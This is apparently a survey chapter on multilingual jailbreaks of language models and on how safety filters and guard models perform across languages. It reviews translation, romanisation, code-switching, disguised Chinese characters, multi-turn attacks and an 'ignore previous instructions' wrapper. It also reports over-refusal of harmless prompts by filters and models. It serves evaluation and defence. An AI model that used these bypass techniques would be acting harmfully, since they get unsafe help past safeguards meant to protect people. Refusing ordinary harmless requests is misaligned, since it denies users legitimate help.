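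The two studies found similar rates in the languages they both tested. GPT-4's rate in Bengali was 13.3% in one and 12.7% in the other, and its rate in English was about 1% in both. Their headline figures differ mainly because Yong and colleagues included languages in which GPT-4 was much weaker and counted a request as successful if it worked in any language in the group. When Deng and colleagues also counted success in any of their three low-resource languages, GPT-4's rate rose from 10.2% to 22.9%.

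The choice of requests also affects the results. In a pilot with 15 requests that OpenAI's testers had designed to get past safeguards, ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to about 11% of requests in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. In another test, the researchers put a well-known English jailbreak text before each request. ChatGPT then gave unsafe replies to 72.1% of requests in English and 80.9% of those in other languages, and the rate varied little between high-resource and low-resource languages.

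### Newer tests of translated requests

In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent 47 MultiJail requests to seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, and judged the replies by hand. Only DeepSeek-V3 had a compliance rate above 10%, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. They conclude that translation alone no longer gets a request past current safeguards.

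That conclusion is a little too strong. Every model had its lowest rate of harmful replies in English. The differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089), but the study used only 47 requests per language, and detecting even a doubling from 10% to 20% would take about 200.

The improvement since 2023 is also smaller than they suggest. They contrast their results with an 83.49% rate for Swahili, which they attribute to Deng and colleagues' test of ChatGPT. Given the averages above, ChatGPT's rate for plain Swahili requests can't have been more than about 16.5%. The higher figure probably comes from the test with the added jailbreak text.

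*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* similarly compares the 9.3% of unsafe replies that Llama 3.1 8B gave outside English with GPT-4's 79%, and suggests that two more years of safety training explain the difference. But the 9.3% is based on one attempt per request and the 79% on four, and the models, requests and most of the languages also differ.

Government bodies from eight countries and the EU found moderate gaps between languages in a joint test. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages including Telugu, Farsi and Swahili. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override the model's instructions. Some prompts were harmless, and a few languages were tested on only part of the set.

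Human annotators judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of replies from one model and 73.7% from the other were acceptable (the report doesn't specify which model is which). The rate for every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the rate for English. A harmless but irrelevant reply could also be judged unacceptable, so these figures don't measure how often attacks succeeded.

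The models were worst at resisting attempts to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, only about half of at least one model's replies to these attempts were acceptable, so even a language with plentiful data can be poorly protected. On privacy, English scored below other languages, trailing the best one by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

### Models that comply more often in English

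English can also have the highest overall rate of unsafe replies, as it did for 22 of the 61 model configurations in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent all of MultiJail to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, asking for ten replies to each request in each of ten languages. GPT-5.2 scored the replies, about 1.9 million in total.

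The 61 configurations cover 16 models, most of them run at four settings that control how random the replies are. Results were similar across settings of the same model. Counted by model, English was worst for six of the 16: all four Grok models, the one DeepSeek model and one of the two Claude models.

The evidence of a difference between languages is strongest for Grok. Its unsafe rate was 22.0% in English, against 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the difference came from versions that answer without first reasoning step by step, which had rates of 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall rate was about 3%, or nine or ten of 315 requests, so a handful of requests could change which language ranks worst.

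The researchers repeated the test with another set of requests, XSafety, and English was again worst in 22 configurations, this time out of 53. They read this as confirmation, although eight Grok configurations had dropped out of the 22 and eight GPT ones had replaced them. The reversal is therefore not limited to one benchmark, but which models show it depends partly on the requests.

The researchers have no explanation for it. They doubt it happens simply because the requests were written in English, since the same requests worked better in other languages against most GPT models.

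### What the statistical model separates

A success rate doesn't show whether a failure came from the model, the request or the language. Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the models are the students, the requests are the questions, and a safe reply is a correct answer:

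P(safe reply) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 50% and σ(2) is 88%. The other symbols mean:

| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | The difficulty that the language adds to every request |
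| τ | The further difficulty of this particular request in this language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

Suppose a model has a θ of 2 and a request has a β of 0 and an α of 1. In English, where δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, the chance of a safe reply is 88%. If γ is 0.5 for Swahili and τ is 1.5 for this request in Swahili, the chance falls to 50%. A plain success rate would show only the fall, while the statistical model attributes a quarter of the added difficulty to the language and three quarters to the request.

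Separating a language's overall effect (γ) from its effects on individual requests (τ) takes an extra assumption, because a language that makes everything harder produces the same results as one that makes each request harder separately. The researchers therefore chose the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. In simulations, this worked well when some requests became harder and others easier, but failed when half of all requests became harder and none became easier.

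In Javanese, 44% of the remaining requests had a τ larger than the language's general effect, as did 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other languages. These requests often concerned physical harms such as theft and weapons. Replies in low-resource languages also varied more when the researchers repeated the same request, so a test that sends each request once is less reliable in those languages.

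The method can also predict results. When the researchers withheld one language completely, it ranked safe replies above unsafe ones 87.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a prediction based only on each model's overall rate. For an unfamiliar family of models, it predicted less well than the average result for each request and language (83.4% against 86.3%).

### Model families differ

Two other studies support the idea that the direction of the gap depends on the model. For *TukaBench* (2026), Akinode, Li and colleagues wrote or adapted harmful requests in seven African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, with native speakers correcting machine translations. They labelled replies as complying, refusing or deflecting (neither helping nor refusing). Each cell gives the percentage in English, then in the African languages. The last column gives the percentage that complied,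 excluding deflections.

| Model | Complied | Refused | Deflected | Complied, without deflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 / 38.1 | 56.3 / 17.8 | 3.8 / 44.1 | 41 / 68 |
| GPT-4o | 16.5 / 23.5 | 79.0 / 60.7 | 4.5 / 15.8 | 17 / 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 / 9.3 | 90.7 / 83.1 | 3.5 / 7.6 | 6 / 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 / 32.6 | 81.0 / 43.4 | 5.0 / 24.0 | 15 / 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 / 2.4 | 76.0 / 53.6 | 21.9 / 44.0 | 3 / 4 |
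| Grok 3 | 32.8 / 31.5 | 59.4 / 45.8 | 7.8 / 22.7 | 36 / 41 |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9 / 11.6 | 78.7 / 78.1 | 3.4 / 10.3 | 19 / 13 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 complied more than twice as often in the African languages as in English, while Grok 4.3 complied less often. Within the GPT family, newer models complied less in every language, but GPT-5.2 still had a gap. (The figures for Grok 3 are incomplete because xAI withdrew it during the study.)

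*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) compared models' responses in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese on a scale from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and averaged 0.53 across all four languages. English makes up a quarter of that average, so the model's average in the other three must be about 0.49. Two DeepSeek models were slightly safer outside English, in line with Zhang and colleagues' result, but Grok 4.3 showed no difference.

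An average over several companies' models can hide the fact that some are less safe in English and others are less safe in other languages. English was the least safe language in Zhang and colleagues' pooled results largely because Grok models made up a quarter of the test and failed more often than the others.

### Replies that are neither help nor refusal

For GPT-3.5, the measured gap between English and the African languages depends heavily on how researchers treat deflections. The model's refusal rate fell from 56.3% in English to 17.8% in the African languages, but its compliance rate was almost the same, so a study that reported only compliance would find almost no gap.

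The problem that *AfriGuard* identified arises here too, because unclear replies kept in the total lower the success rate just as refusals do. In 2023, for example, the rate for Guarani was low, but two thirds of GPT-4's replies were unclear, and it complied in nearly half of the rest. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) raises the same objection to tests based on free-form replies.

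Leaving out deflections is an imperfect correction, because the model might have refused many of those requests if it had understood them. Some deflections also have causes other than language. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of requests in English, though it presumably understood them.

This matters for the claim that Grok is safer outside English. In Akinode and colleagues' test, Grok 4.3 refused equally often in English and the African languages. It complied less in the African languages, but deflections rose by a similar amount, so it may have understood less. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in the Grok models they tested and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of replies. After they removed those replies, the models still did 6 to 10 points worse in English. But they checked only for failures to understand the language, which is a narrower category than deflection.

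### Translation errors can raise or lower the rate

A bad translation can make an attack fail because the model no longer understands the request, or make the model look unsafe because the request has become harmless. In the Bengali part of MultiJail, one request asks about selling "medicine" to children where the English says "drugs", and another asks about warming up a car instead of hot-wiring it. A helpful answer to such a question may be counted as compliance with the original request.

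Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations in MultiJail, and the raters found noticeable problems in 11% of them. Native speakers had also produced the translations, and a second group had checked a sample. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so errors distort individual requests much more than the general pattern. In a separate check, GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English requests as mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

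Deng and colleagues found little difference between ChatGPT's average unsafe rate with human translation (10.2%) and with machine translation (11.2%). Marx and Dunaiski, by contrast, call translation quality the critical factor in low-resource languages. Their evidence comes from longer conversations, in which another factor also changed.

### One message or a whole conversation

Marx and Dunaiski also tested 55 conversations in which the harmful aim emerges over several messages. They first sent machine translations of fixed scripts. Native speakers then held similar conversations with three of the models and adapted their messages to the replies.

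| Language | Fixed script, range across models | Fixed script, average | Led by a person, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7–83.6% | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 60.0–78.2% | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 41.8–70.9% | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Zulu | 21.8–58.2% | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| Xhosa | 21.8–58.2% | 45.7% | 58.0% |

English was the safest language when models received single messages, but it had the highest average rate of harmful replies when they received fixed conversation scripts. The scripts came from a collection of English conversations that had already succeeded against AI models, which favours attacks in English. Models also gave more irrelevant replies to prompts in Zulu and Xhosa.

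When people took over, the rate rose by about 12 points in Zulu and Xhosa, which Marx and Dunaiski attribute to better translation. But it rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation, so people's ability to respond to what the model said could account for the whole increase in Zulu and Xhosa. The samples were also small, with between 9 and 26 conversations per model in each language, and only one person tested Swahili.

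In every language, both kinds of conversation succeeded far more often than single requests. This is the more important result for a developer, because a test made up only of single translated requests will miss most of this risk.

### Human and automated judges

Most large studies use a language model to judge replies, and that model's errors can differ between languages. In the joint government test, the automated judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese replies, 15.0% of Telugu and 10.6% of Mandarin, but on no more than 5% of replies in four of the ten languages. Differences this large could create or conceal a safety gap of 10 points.

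The most common disagreement was over replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information, which the judge often passed. Vij and colleagues saw such replies in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili, and in some English replies about privacy. An automated test may therefore underestimate harm most in languages where models tend to warn before complying.

Agreement was higher in Zhang and colleagues' study, where two people agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300 replies. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge still raised GPT-4o mini's measured unsafe rate from 6.6% to 9.7%. Three automated judges disagreed more often about Javanese replies (16.0%) than about Italian ones (7.3%). Akinode and colleagues also found that their judge agreed less with native speakers in lower-resource languages and less widely supported scripts.

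Human judges also need local knowledge. The Canadian team that assessed Cantonese pointed out that one prompt about copying a T. S. Eliot poem no longer tested for copyright infringement in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

### Refusal signals inside small models

Researchers can avoid relying on unreliable judges by examining the model's internals. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) does this for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its dataset, LoDNA, contains machine-translated harmful requests corrected by native speakers, and a second version of each request adapted to local culture.

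When a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English prompts, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Earlier research links the resulting direction, r(English), to refusal. They calculated the same difference in each African language and measured how much of the English signal it contained:

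retained share = [r(English) · r(language)] / [r(English) · r(English)] × 100

A share of 100% means that harmful prompts in the language produce the full English signal. Zero means that they produce none of it, and a negative share means that they move the model the opposite way. These are the results for directly translated prompts at one middle layer of three of the models:

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
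|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained a substantial share. Shares for culturally adapted prompts were mostly within a few points of those for unadapted prompts. Hausa and Twi also retained less than 10% in all three models, although they use Latin letters, so a non-Latin script can't be the only cause of the loss.

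Oppong and colleagues also calculated how likely the models were to produce a standard refusal such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the local language. The average was about 1%, and they conclude that the models fail to start a refusal in more than 98.8% of cases. The measure can't support so precise a claim, because a model can refuse in other words. The averages also cover only the African languages, so they don't show how far refusals fell compared with English.

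The missing signal has at least two possible causes. A model may understand a harmful request but fail to connect it with refusal, as seems to have happened when Mistral gave a coherent, harmful answer in Swahili. Or it may not understand the request. Native speakers found repetition, switches between languages and corrupted Amharic script in the models' replies. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and cite another study that found that languages covered by safety training share the refusal direction.

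LoDNA doesn't contradict the low rates that Marx and Dunaiski measured for single requests in Swahili, because it didn't count harmful answers and its models are small open ones that their developers had not specifically trained for safety in African languages.

### Which models the evidence covers

| Study | Models tested | Who judged the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | GPT-4 | People |
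| Deng and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with a smaller test of three open models | GPT-4 |
| Vij and colleagues | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | People |
| Marx and Dunaiski | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 3 mini | People |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 mostly small or fast models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
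| Akinode and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and others | GPT-4.1, with human checks |
| Oppong and colleagues | Mistral, Llama, Qwen2.5 and AfriqueQwen, 7 to 8 billion parameters | No count of harmful replies |
| Naphade | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and 12 others | GPT-5.4 mini |

None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The most recent models in the table, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, received perfect scores in all four languages, but filters in the companies' interfaces blocked every request before it reached the models. The scores therefore don't show how the models themselves behave in Spanish or Japanese. The test included no low-resource language and didn't measure how many harmless requests the filters would block.

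GPT-5.2 complied with 9.3% of harmful requests in African languages and 5.8% in English. This is the best evidence on low-resource languages for a recent large model. Both rates are probably higher than they would be for a random sample of harmful requests, because the researchers had removed some requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, may contain newer figures, but the 2025 review described at the start found that few of them mentioned safety tests in several languages. Before relying on a multilingual score from a system card, a developer should check whether the card reports each language separately, whether native speakers wrote or corrected the requests, how the test counted unclear replies, and whether the model or a separate filter refused the requests.

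## Testing romanised, mixed-language and disguised non-Latin text

Most of the attack tests described so far used standard spelling, but many people don't write that way. *The Invisible Gap* estimates that hundreds of millions of people use digital services through romanised Indian languages. Blocking such text shuts out ordinary users, but a filter that can't read it lets harmful content through, as three guard models did with romanised Hindi in the hate-speech test.

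South Asian languages have no standard spelling in Latin letters, which makes even identifying the language hard, according to *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025). Romanisation also changes the token counts and perplexity that statistical filters rely on. Romanised Tamil takes 2.58 times as many tokens per word as Tamil script with the tokeniser in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026). *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites a benchmark in which romanised Sinhala had far higher perplexity than Sinhala script.

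Models may also understand romanised text less well. In the maternal health study described earlier, they sorted romanised messages by urgency less accurately. Khullar and colleagues then kept only the messages that the model appeared to understand in both scripts. Romanisation still lowered F1 scores on these messages by 3.8 points on average, and by 11.2 in Kannada, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation.

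Mixing languages adds another difficulty. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested instructions that combine English with an Indian language in Latin letters, and most models scored below 50% at detecting toxicity. The evidence on comprehension is less consistent, as *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) found no clear difference in how well models understood mixed-language questions in Latin letters and in native script.

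### The same Bangla prompts in three forms

Bangla (Bengali) has about 250 million speakers, who write it in its own script, in Latin letters and mixed with other languages. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 2,049 prompts in all three forms. A language model romanised the prompts, and software made the mixed version by replacing about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones, but nobody checked the conversions by hand.

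The table gives the percentage of 1,351 unsafe prompts that each system labelled safe. These prompts include insults as well as requests for harmful help.

| System | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general-purpose models, average | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |

Romanisation roughly doubled the miss rates of PolyGuard and of IndicGuard, which was built for Indian languages. Mixing languages had much less effect. Llama Guard 3 did slightly better on romanised text, but it missed more than half of the unsafe prompts in every form.

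The six models' own answers changed less on average. They complied with 35.8% of harmful requests in Bangla script and 34.0% in romanised Bangla. With romanised requests, compliance rose from 44.2% to 53.0% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 24.3% to 29.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but fell sharply for Command A+ and for TigerLLM, a Bangla model. Kabir and colleagues think the last two did not understand the romanised text, because they also stopped giving useful answers to prompts that were merely offensive.

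The study provides little evidence about false alarms. The models flagged only 0.8% of the harmless Bangla-script prompts, but most of those prompts were product complaints written to a fixed template, which are easy to recognise as harmless.

A classifier's results on one written form of a language don't predict its results on another. A small classifier trained only on Bangla script had an average F1 across four risk levels of 87.2 on that script and 39.4 on romanised text.

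### A test in which romanisation seemed to help

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, report a seemingly opposite result. Across 12 models and 12 South Asian languages, their "jailbreak success rate" was 75.5% in native script, 41.6% in romanised text, and 48.8% when some lines were in native script and others in Latin letters. The drop from native script to romanised text was largest in Urdu (80.0% to 36.9%) and smallest in Tamil (67.9% to 44.8%).

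However, the tasks used to measure these rates were harmless. The researchers took passages from Wikipedia and surrounded them with wording typical of attacks, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. The model had to state in a fixed format whether it would comply, refuse or abstain, and each decision to comply counted as a successful attack. The lower rate for romanised text could therefore mean that models refused harmless tasks more often, or that they understood less of the text.

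The study also measured how often models refused plain harmless requests. The table shows six of the 12 models.

| Model | Change in "success" when romanised, in points | Harmless requests refused, fixed format | Harmless requests refused, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −9.2 | 65.4% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | −21.9 | 3.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −42.5 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −63.6 | 28.0% | 0% |
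| Ministral 8B | −35.3 | 92.0% | 11% |
| Sarvam 1 | −0.1 | 91.5% | 17% |

On average, the 12 models refused about half of the harmless requests in the fixed format and about 3% in free text. The fixed format's demand for an explicit decision seems to have caused most of the refusals. The free-text test had only 120 harmless requests, ten per language, so a model that refused none of them could still have a true refusal rate of up to 3.1%. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri don't break these refusals down by spelling.

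Some of the published rates are also hard to reconcile. Llama 3.1 405B has a success rate of 92.2%, but only 67.5% of its replies followed the required format. Under the study's rules, malformed replies count as abstaining, so the success rate must exclude some replies.

*IndicJR* is therefore weak evidence that romanisation makes models safer. In free text, the models failed to refuse between 12% and 21% of its plainly harmful requests, but this result isn't broken down by spelling either.

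### Four kinds of change in 18 languages

In the ICML workshop paper *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) changed 385 harmful English prompts in four ways. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse. The percentages below are the share of prompts that a model did not refuse.

| Change | Where models were weakest | Examples |
|---|---|---|
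| Plain translation | Low-resource languages | Llama: about 8% on average in high-resource languages, 100% in Yoruba |
| Repeated machine translation | Languages with moderate resources | Hindi on Llama: 48%, against 15% for plain translation |
| Change of script | Languages with non-Latin scripts | Llama: 99% in romanised Hindi and Korean |
| Mixing with English | Less dependent on resources | Yoruba: 62% on Aya, 82% on Llama |

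A developer who tested only plain Hindi translations on Llama would see a success rate of 15% and might consider Hindi speakers reasonably well protected. But the 99% for romanised Hindi probably overstates the danger, because any reply the judging model did not classify as a refusal counted as a success. The researchers excluded very short replies and those in the wrong language, but a fluent reply to a misunderstood request would still count.

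Some of the script results look like errors. Qwen failed to refuse 75% of plain Yoruba translations and 90% of Scottish Gaelic ones, but that rate fell to zero in both after romanisation. Both languages already use Latin letters, so romanising them should change little beyond the accents. The French prompts were converted into Cyrillic, which few people would do.

*Minionese* also found more weakness in mixed-language text than *BanglaShield* did. *Minionese* kept most of each prompt in English, whereas *BanglaShield* replaced words throughout a Bangla prompt. An earlier study, *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024), combined up to ten languages in a query and reported 46.7% more successful attacks than with standard attacks in English. Few people write that way, so a test for a real service should copy the mixtures its users produce.

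Each harmful prompt in *Minionese* has a harmless counterpart of similar length and structure, but the paper doesn't report how often models refused the harmless prompts. Without those rates, it can't show whether a model that refused a harmful romanised prompt had recognised the harm or would refuse any romanised text.

### What a Bangla filter gained and lost

*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) measured both kinds of error for a small filter that screens prompts before a chatbot receives them. The filter keeps the original text and adds cleaned-up copies, for example with normalised characters or with Bangla equivalents of common romanised words. A simple classifier then estimates the risk. The filter blocks a prompt if the risk is high or the classifier is too unsure.

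Each cell gives the percentage without the filter, then with it.

| Chatbot | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.8 → 6.3 | 2.2 → 44.4 |
| BanglaLLama 3B | 100.0 → 6.3 | 0.0 → 43.3 |
| TituLLM 3B | 100.0 → 6.3 | 0.0 → 42.2 |
| TigerLLM 1B | 92.7 → 8.8 | 2.2 → 39.3 |

The attack success rates without the filter are probably overestimates. The scoring software counted any reply to an unsafe prompt as a success unless it contained a refusal phrase. Claude's replies often reached a limit of 128 tokens, which may have cut off some refusals. Some "unsafe" prompts also seem harmless, such as one that asks whether the chatbot has protection against attempts to reveal its instructions.

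Refusals of harmless prompts were most common in dialect and colloquial Bangla, where the first three chatbots each refused 73.3% with the filter in place. Hassan and Hossain say they used 354 test prompts, but the percentages for these three chatbots fit a smaller set of 186, with 16 harmful and 15 harmless prompts in each of six forms. If so, 73.3% is 11 of 15 prompts, with a 95% Wilson interval of 48% to 89%. The three results are also not independent, because the same filter screened the same prompts each time.

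The results for TigerLLM with the filter do fit the full test set. It refused 17 of 28 harmless dialect prompts (60.7%, interval 42% to 76%) and 10 of 30 in standard Bangla (33.3%, interval 19% to 51%). A penalty for dialect is likely, but the intervals overlap, so its size is very uncertain. The dialect prompts also came from a separate collection of hate speech research data, so their content may have been harder to judge.

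The miss rate is just as uncertain. With the filter, one of 16 harmful romanised prompts reached Claude and got an answer, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 28%.

The filter's uncertainty rule seems to account for more than half of the false alarms. Of the 90 harmless prompts, 38 went unanswered, and the filter must have blocked all 38 because TituLLM itself refused nothing. The classifier labelled only 18 harmless prompts unsafe, so the filter presumably blocked the other 20 under its uncertainty rule. Hassan and Hossain suggest that the filter treats dialect and noisy spelling as uncertain, so many of these false alarms would affect people who write that way.

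The classifier also received a label stating which of the six forms each prompt was in. A live service would have to identify the form itself, and it would sometimes be wrong.

### Disguised Chinese characters

The usual rules for look-alikes deal with one letter that stands in for another, but a Chinese character can also be split into its parts. For example, 加 ("add") becomes 力口, the characters for "strength" and "mouth". The Japanese katakana カロ look similar too.

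Both versions pass the mixed-script test, even within a Chinese sentence, because Han characters and katakana both count as Japanese. The skeleton test replaces characters one at a time, so it can match 力口 with 加 only if Unicode's data file lists them as look-alikes.

In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered 980 Chinese texts in these two ways and asked 12 language models to judge the original and altered versions. Two people who saw the altered characters without any context identified the originals 99% of the time. On the altered texts, the models' miss rate rose by 6.1 percentage points (95% interval 4.9 to 7.3) and their false-positive rate by 4.7 points (3.4 to 6.1).

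Both error rates rose, so changing the cut-off would lower one only by raising the other. When the researchers altered only words that did not determine the label, the false-positive rate still rose by 4.8 points. This suggests that models sometimes treat strange writing itself as a sign of harm. Wang and colleagues warn against building that assumption into filters, because dialect, mixed scripts and creative typography are not inherently harmful.

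After the alteration, 24.3% of the decisions that had been correct for the original text became wrong. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points because many wrong decisions became right. Some of these changes may have little to do with disguise. In the test of agent guards, a placebo showed that changing only the spaces can alter a decision, but this study had no such placebo.

The labels add further uncertainty. Two annotators agreed only modestly on the four categories before the researchers settled disagreements (Cohen's kappa was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The false-positive rate covers texts whose meaning was too unclear to label as well as clearly harmless ones.

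### A test set for Bangla

A test set for one language needs harmful and harmless items in every form that its users write. For Bangla, this means at least these six forms. The example in each row means "How did your exam go?"

| Form | Harmless example | How to collect the items |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | তোমার পরীক্ষা কেমন হলো? | Native speakers write or check them |
| Romanised | tomar porikkha kemon holo? | Several people romanise them, because spelling varies |
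| Code-switched, two scripts | তোমার exam কেমন হলো? | Bilingual speakers choose which words to switch |
| Code-switched, Latin letters | tomar exam kemon holo? | The same speakers type them as they would in a chat |
| Dialect (here Sylheti) | তুমার পরীক্ষা কিলা অইছে? | Speakers of each dialect reword the standard items |
| Noisy spelling | তোমার পরিক্ষা কেমন হলো | Writers copy common errors from real messages |

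All four studies that tested romanised text used software to produce it, so none of them shows how filters handle the spellings people actually use. A study using romanised text written by people would show this.

The harmless items should include ordinary messages and close counterparts of the harmful ones. The standard items should also include words that need a joining control character, such as র‍্যাম ("RAM"), to test whether an earlier cleaning step damages them.

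Deliberately disguised text needs its own rows, with the same alterations applied to harmful and harmless items. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* does this for Russian, with about 345 harmful and 450 harmless requests for each kind of alteration. As noted earlier, detecting a doubling from 10% to 20% takes 200 harmful and 200 harmless items per form. A Bangla test set would therefore need 2,400 rows to cover the six forms, plus rows for disguised text.

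Using the same items in every form makes smaller differences detectable. Suppose a filter misses 20 of 200 harmful prompts in standard Bangla and 32 when they are romanised. If these were two separate sets of prompts, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.07). With paired prompts, the developer can use McNemar's test, as Kabir and colleagues did:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of prompts missed only when romanised, and c is the number missed only in standard Bangla. If 16 prompts were missed in both forms, b is 16 and c is 4, so χ² is 11² / 20, or 6.05. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so this difference probably isn't due to chance.

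The developer should report both error rates separately for each form. The test should use the same reply format as the live service, because *IndicJR* found that the format alone could change a model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to more than 90%.

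## Reducing false alarms without weakening protection

Once a team knows both error rates in each language, it can choose among several remedies. Some only move errors from one group to another, while others can reduce both kinds.

| Remedy | False alarms | Misses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script rules only for names and addresses | Fall | Disguised messages reach the next layer | Almost none | Follows from the rules |
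| Odd characters as one signal | Fall, compared with blocking | May rise | Labelled examples in each language | Indirect |
| Translation into English | Can fall | Can fall, unless the translator refuses | A second model for every message | Toxicity tests in 17 languages, without error rates |
| A cut-off for each language | Fall where the shared cut-off was too strict | Rise in the same languages | Hundreds of labels per language | Large tests, mostly of other tasks |
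| Training data in the language | Can fall | Can fall | Native speakers' time | Few results on false alarms |
| A small guard for one language | Barely tested | Very low in one test | One model per language | Bangla |
| Human review and appeals | Some blocks become delays | Depend on the reviewers | Staff who know the dialect | No error rates |

### Odd characters as a clue

A service can keep Unicode's script rules for usernames and links but stop applying them to message text. This removes every false alarm the rules cause in messages, including the automatic rejection of Cherokee and N'Ko. Before making the change, the team should count the harmful messages that only these rules caught, because later layers of defence will have to catch them.

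An odd character can still count as evidence. Suppose 30% of attacks and 3% of harmless messages contain a word that mixes scripts, and one message in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 messages, 30 attacks and 2,997 harmless messages would contain such a word. If a rule blocked them all, 99% of the messages it blocked would be harmless.

But the mixed word is ten times as common in attacks as in harmless messages, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by ten. If a guard model puts the chance of an attack at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), the mixed word raises it to 71% (10 to 4). In a language where 12% of harmless messages contain such words, it raises the chance only to 38%. The weight given to mixed words therefore has to differ between languages. The calculation assumes that the guard has not already reacted to the odd characters, but the models in the test of disguised Chinese sometimes did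 react to them.

### Translating before judging

Translation lets a service use an English classifier for every language. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared this approach with direct classification on toxic comments in 17 languages. Where no available classifier had been trained on the same kind of data, translation gave a higher AUC in 13 of 16 languages, but where one had, it did so in only three of seven.

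The comparison is somewhat biased towards translation, because the researchers picked the best of many combinations of translator and classifier after seeing the results. They also report no false-positive rates. A higher AUC means some cut-offs could reduce both false alarms and missed detections, but a team still has to find one that does so for its own messages.

Translation helped more in languages with more text on the web, so it helps least where classifiers are often weakest. In six of seven low-resource languages, it still did better than using Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, to classify the original text.

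A translation model can also refuse to translate a harmful message. While building HaloGuard's training data, Astroware AI found that its translation models typically refused 5% to 20% of harmful prompts, depending on the language. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a Swahili refusal that an English keyword check missed and that entered the data labelled as harmless. In a live filter, a classifier would probably classify "I can't translate this" as harmless and let the original message through. When translation fails, the filter should ignore the translator's output and classify the original text instead.

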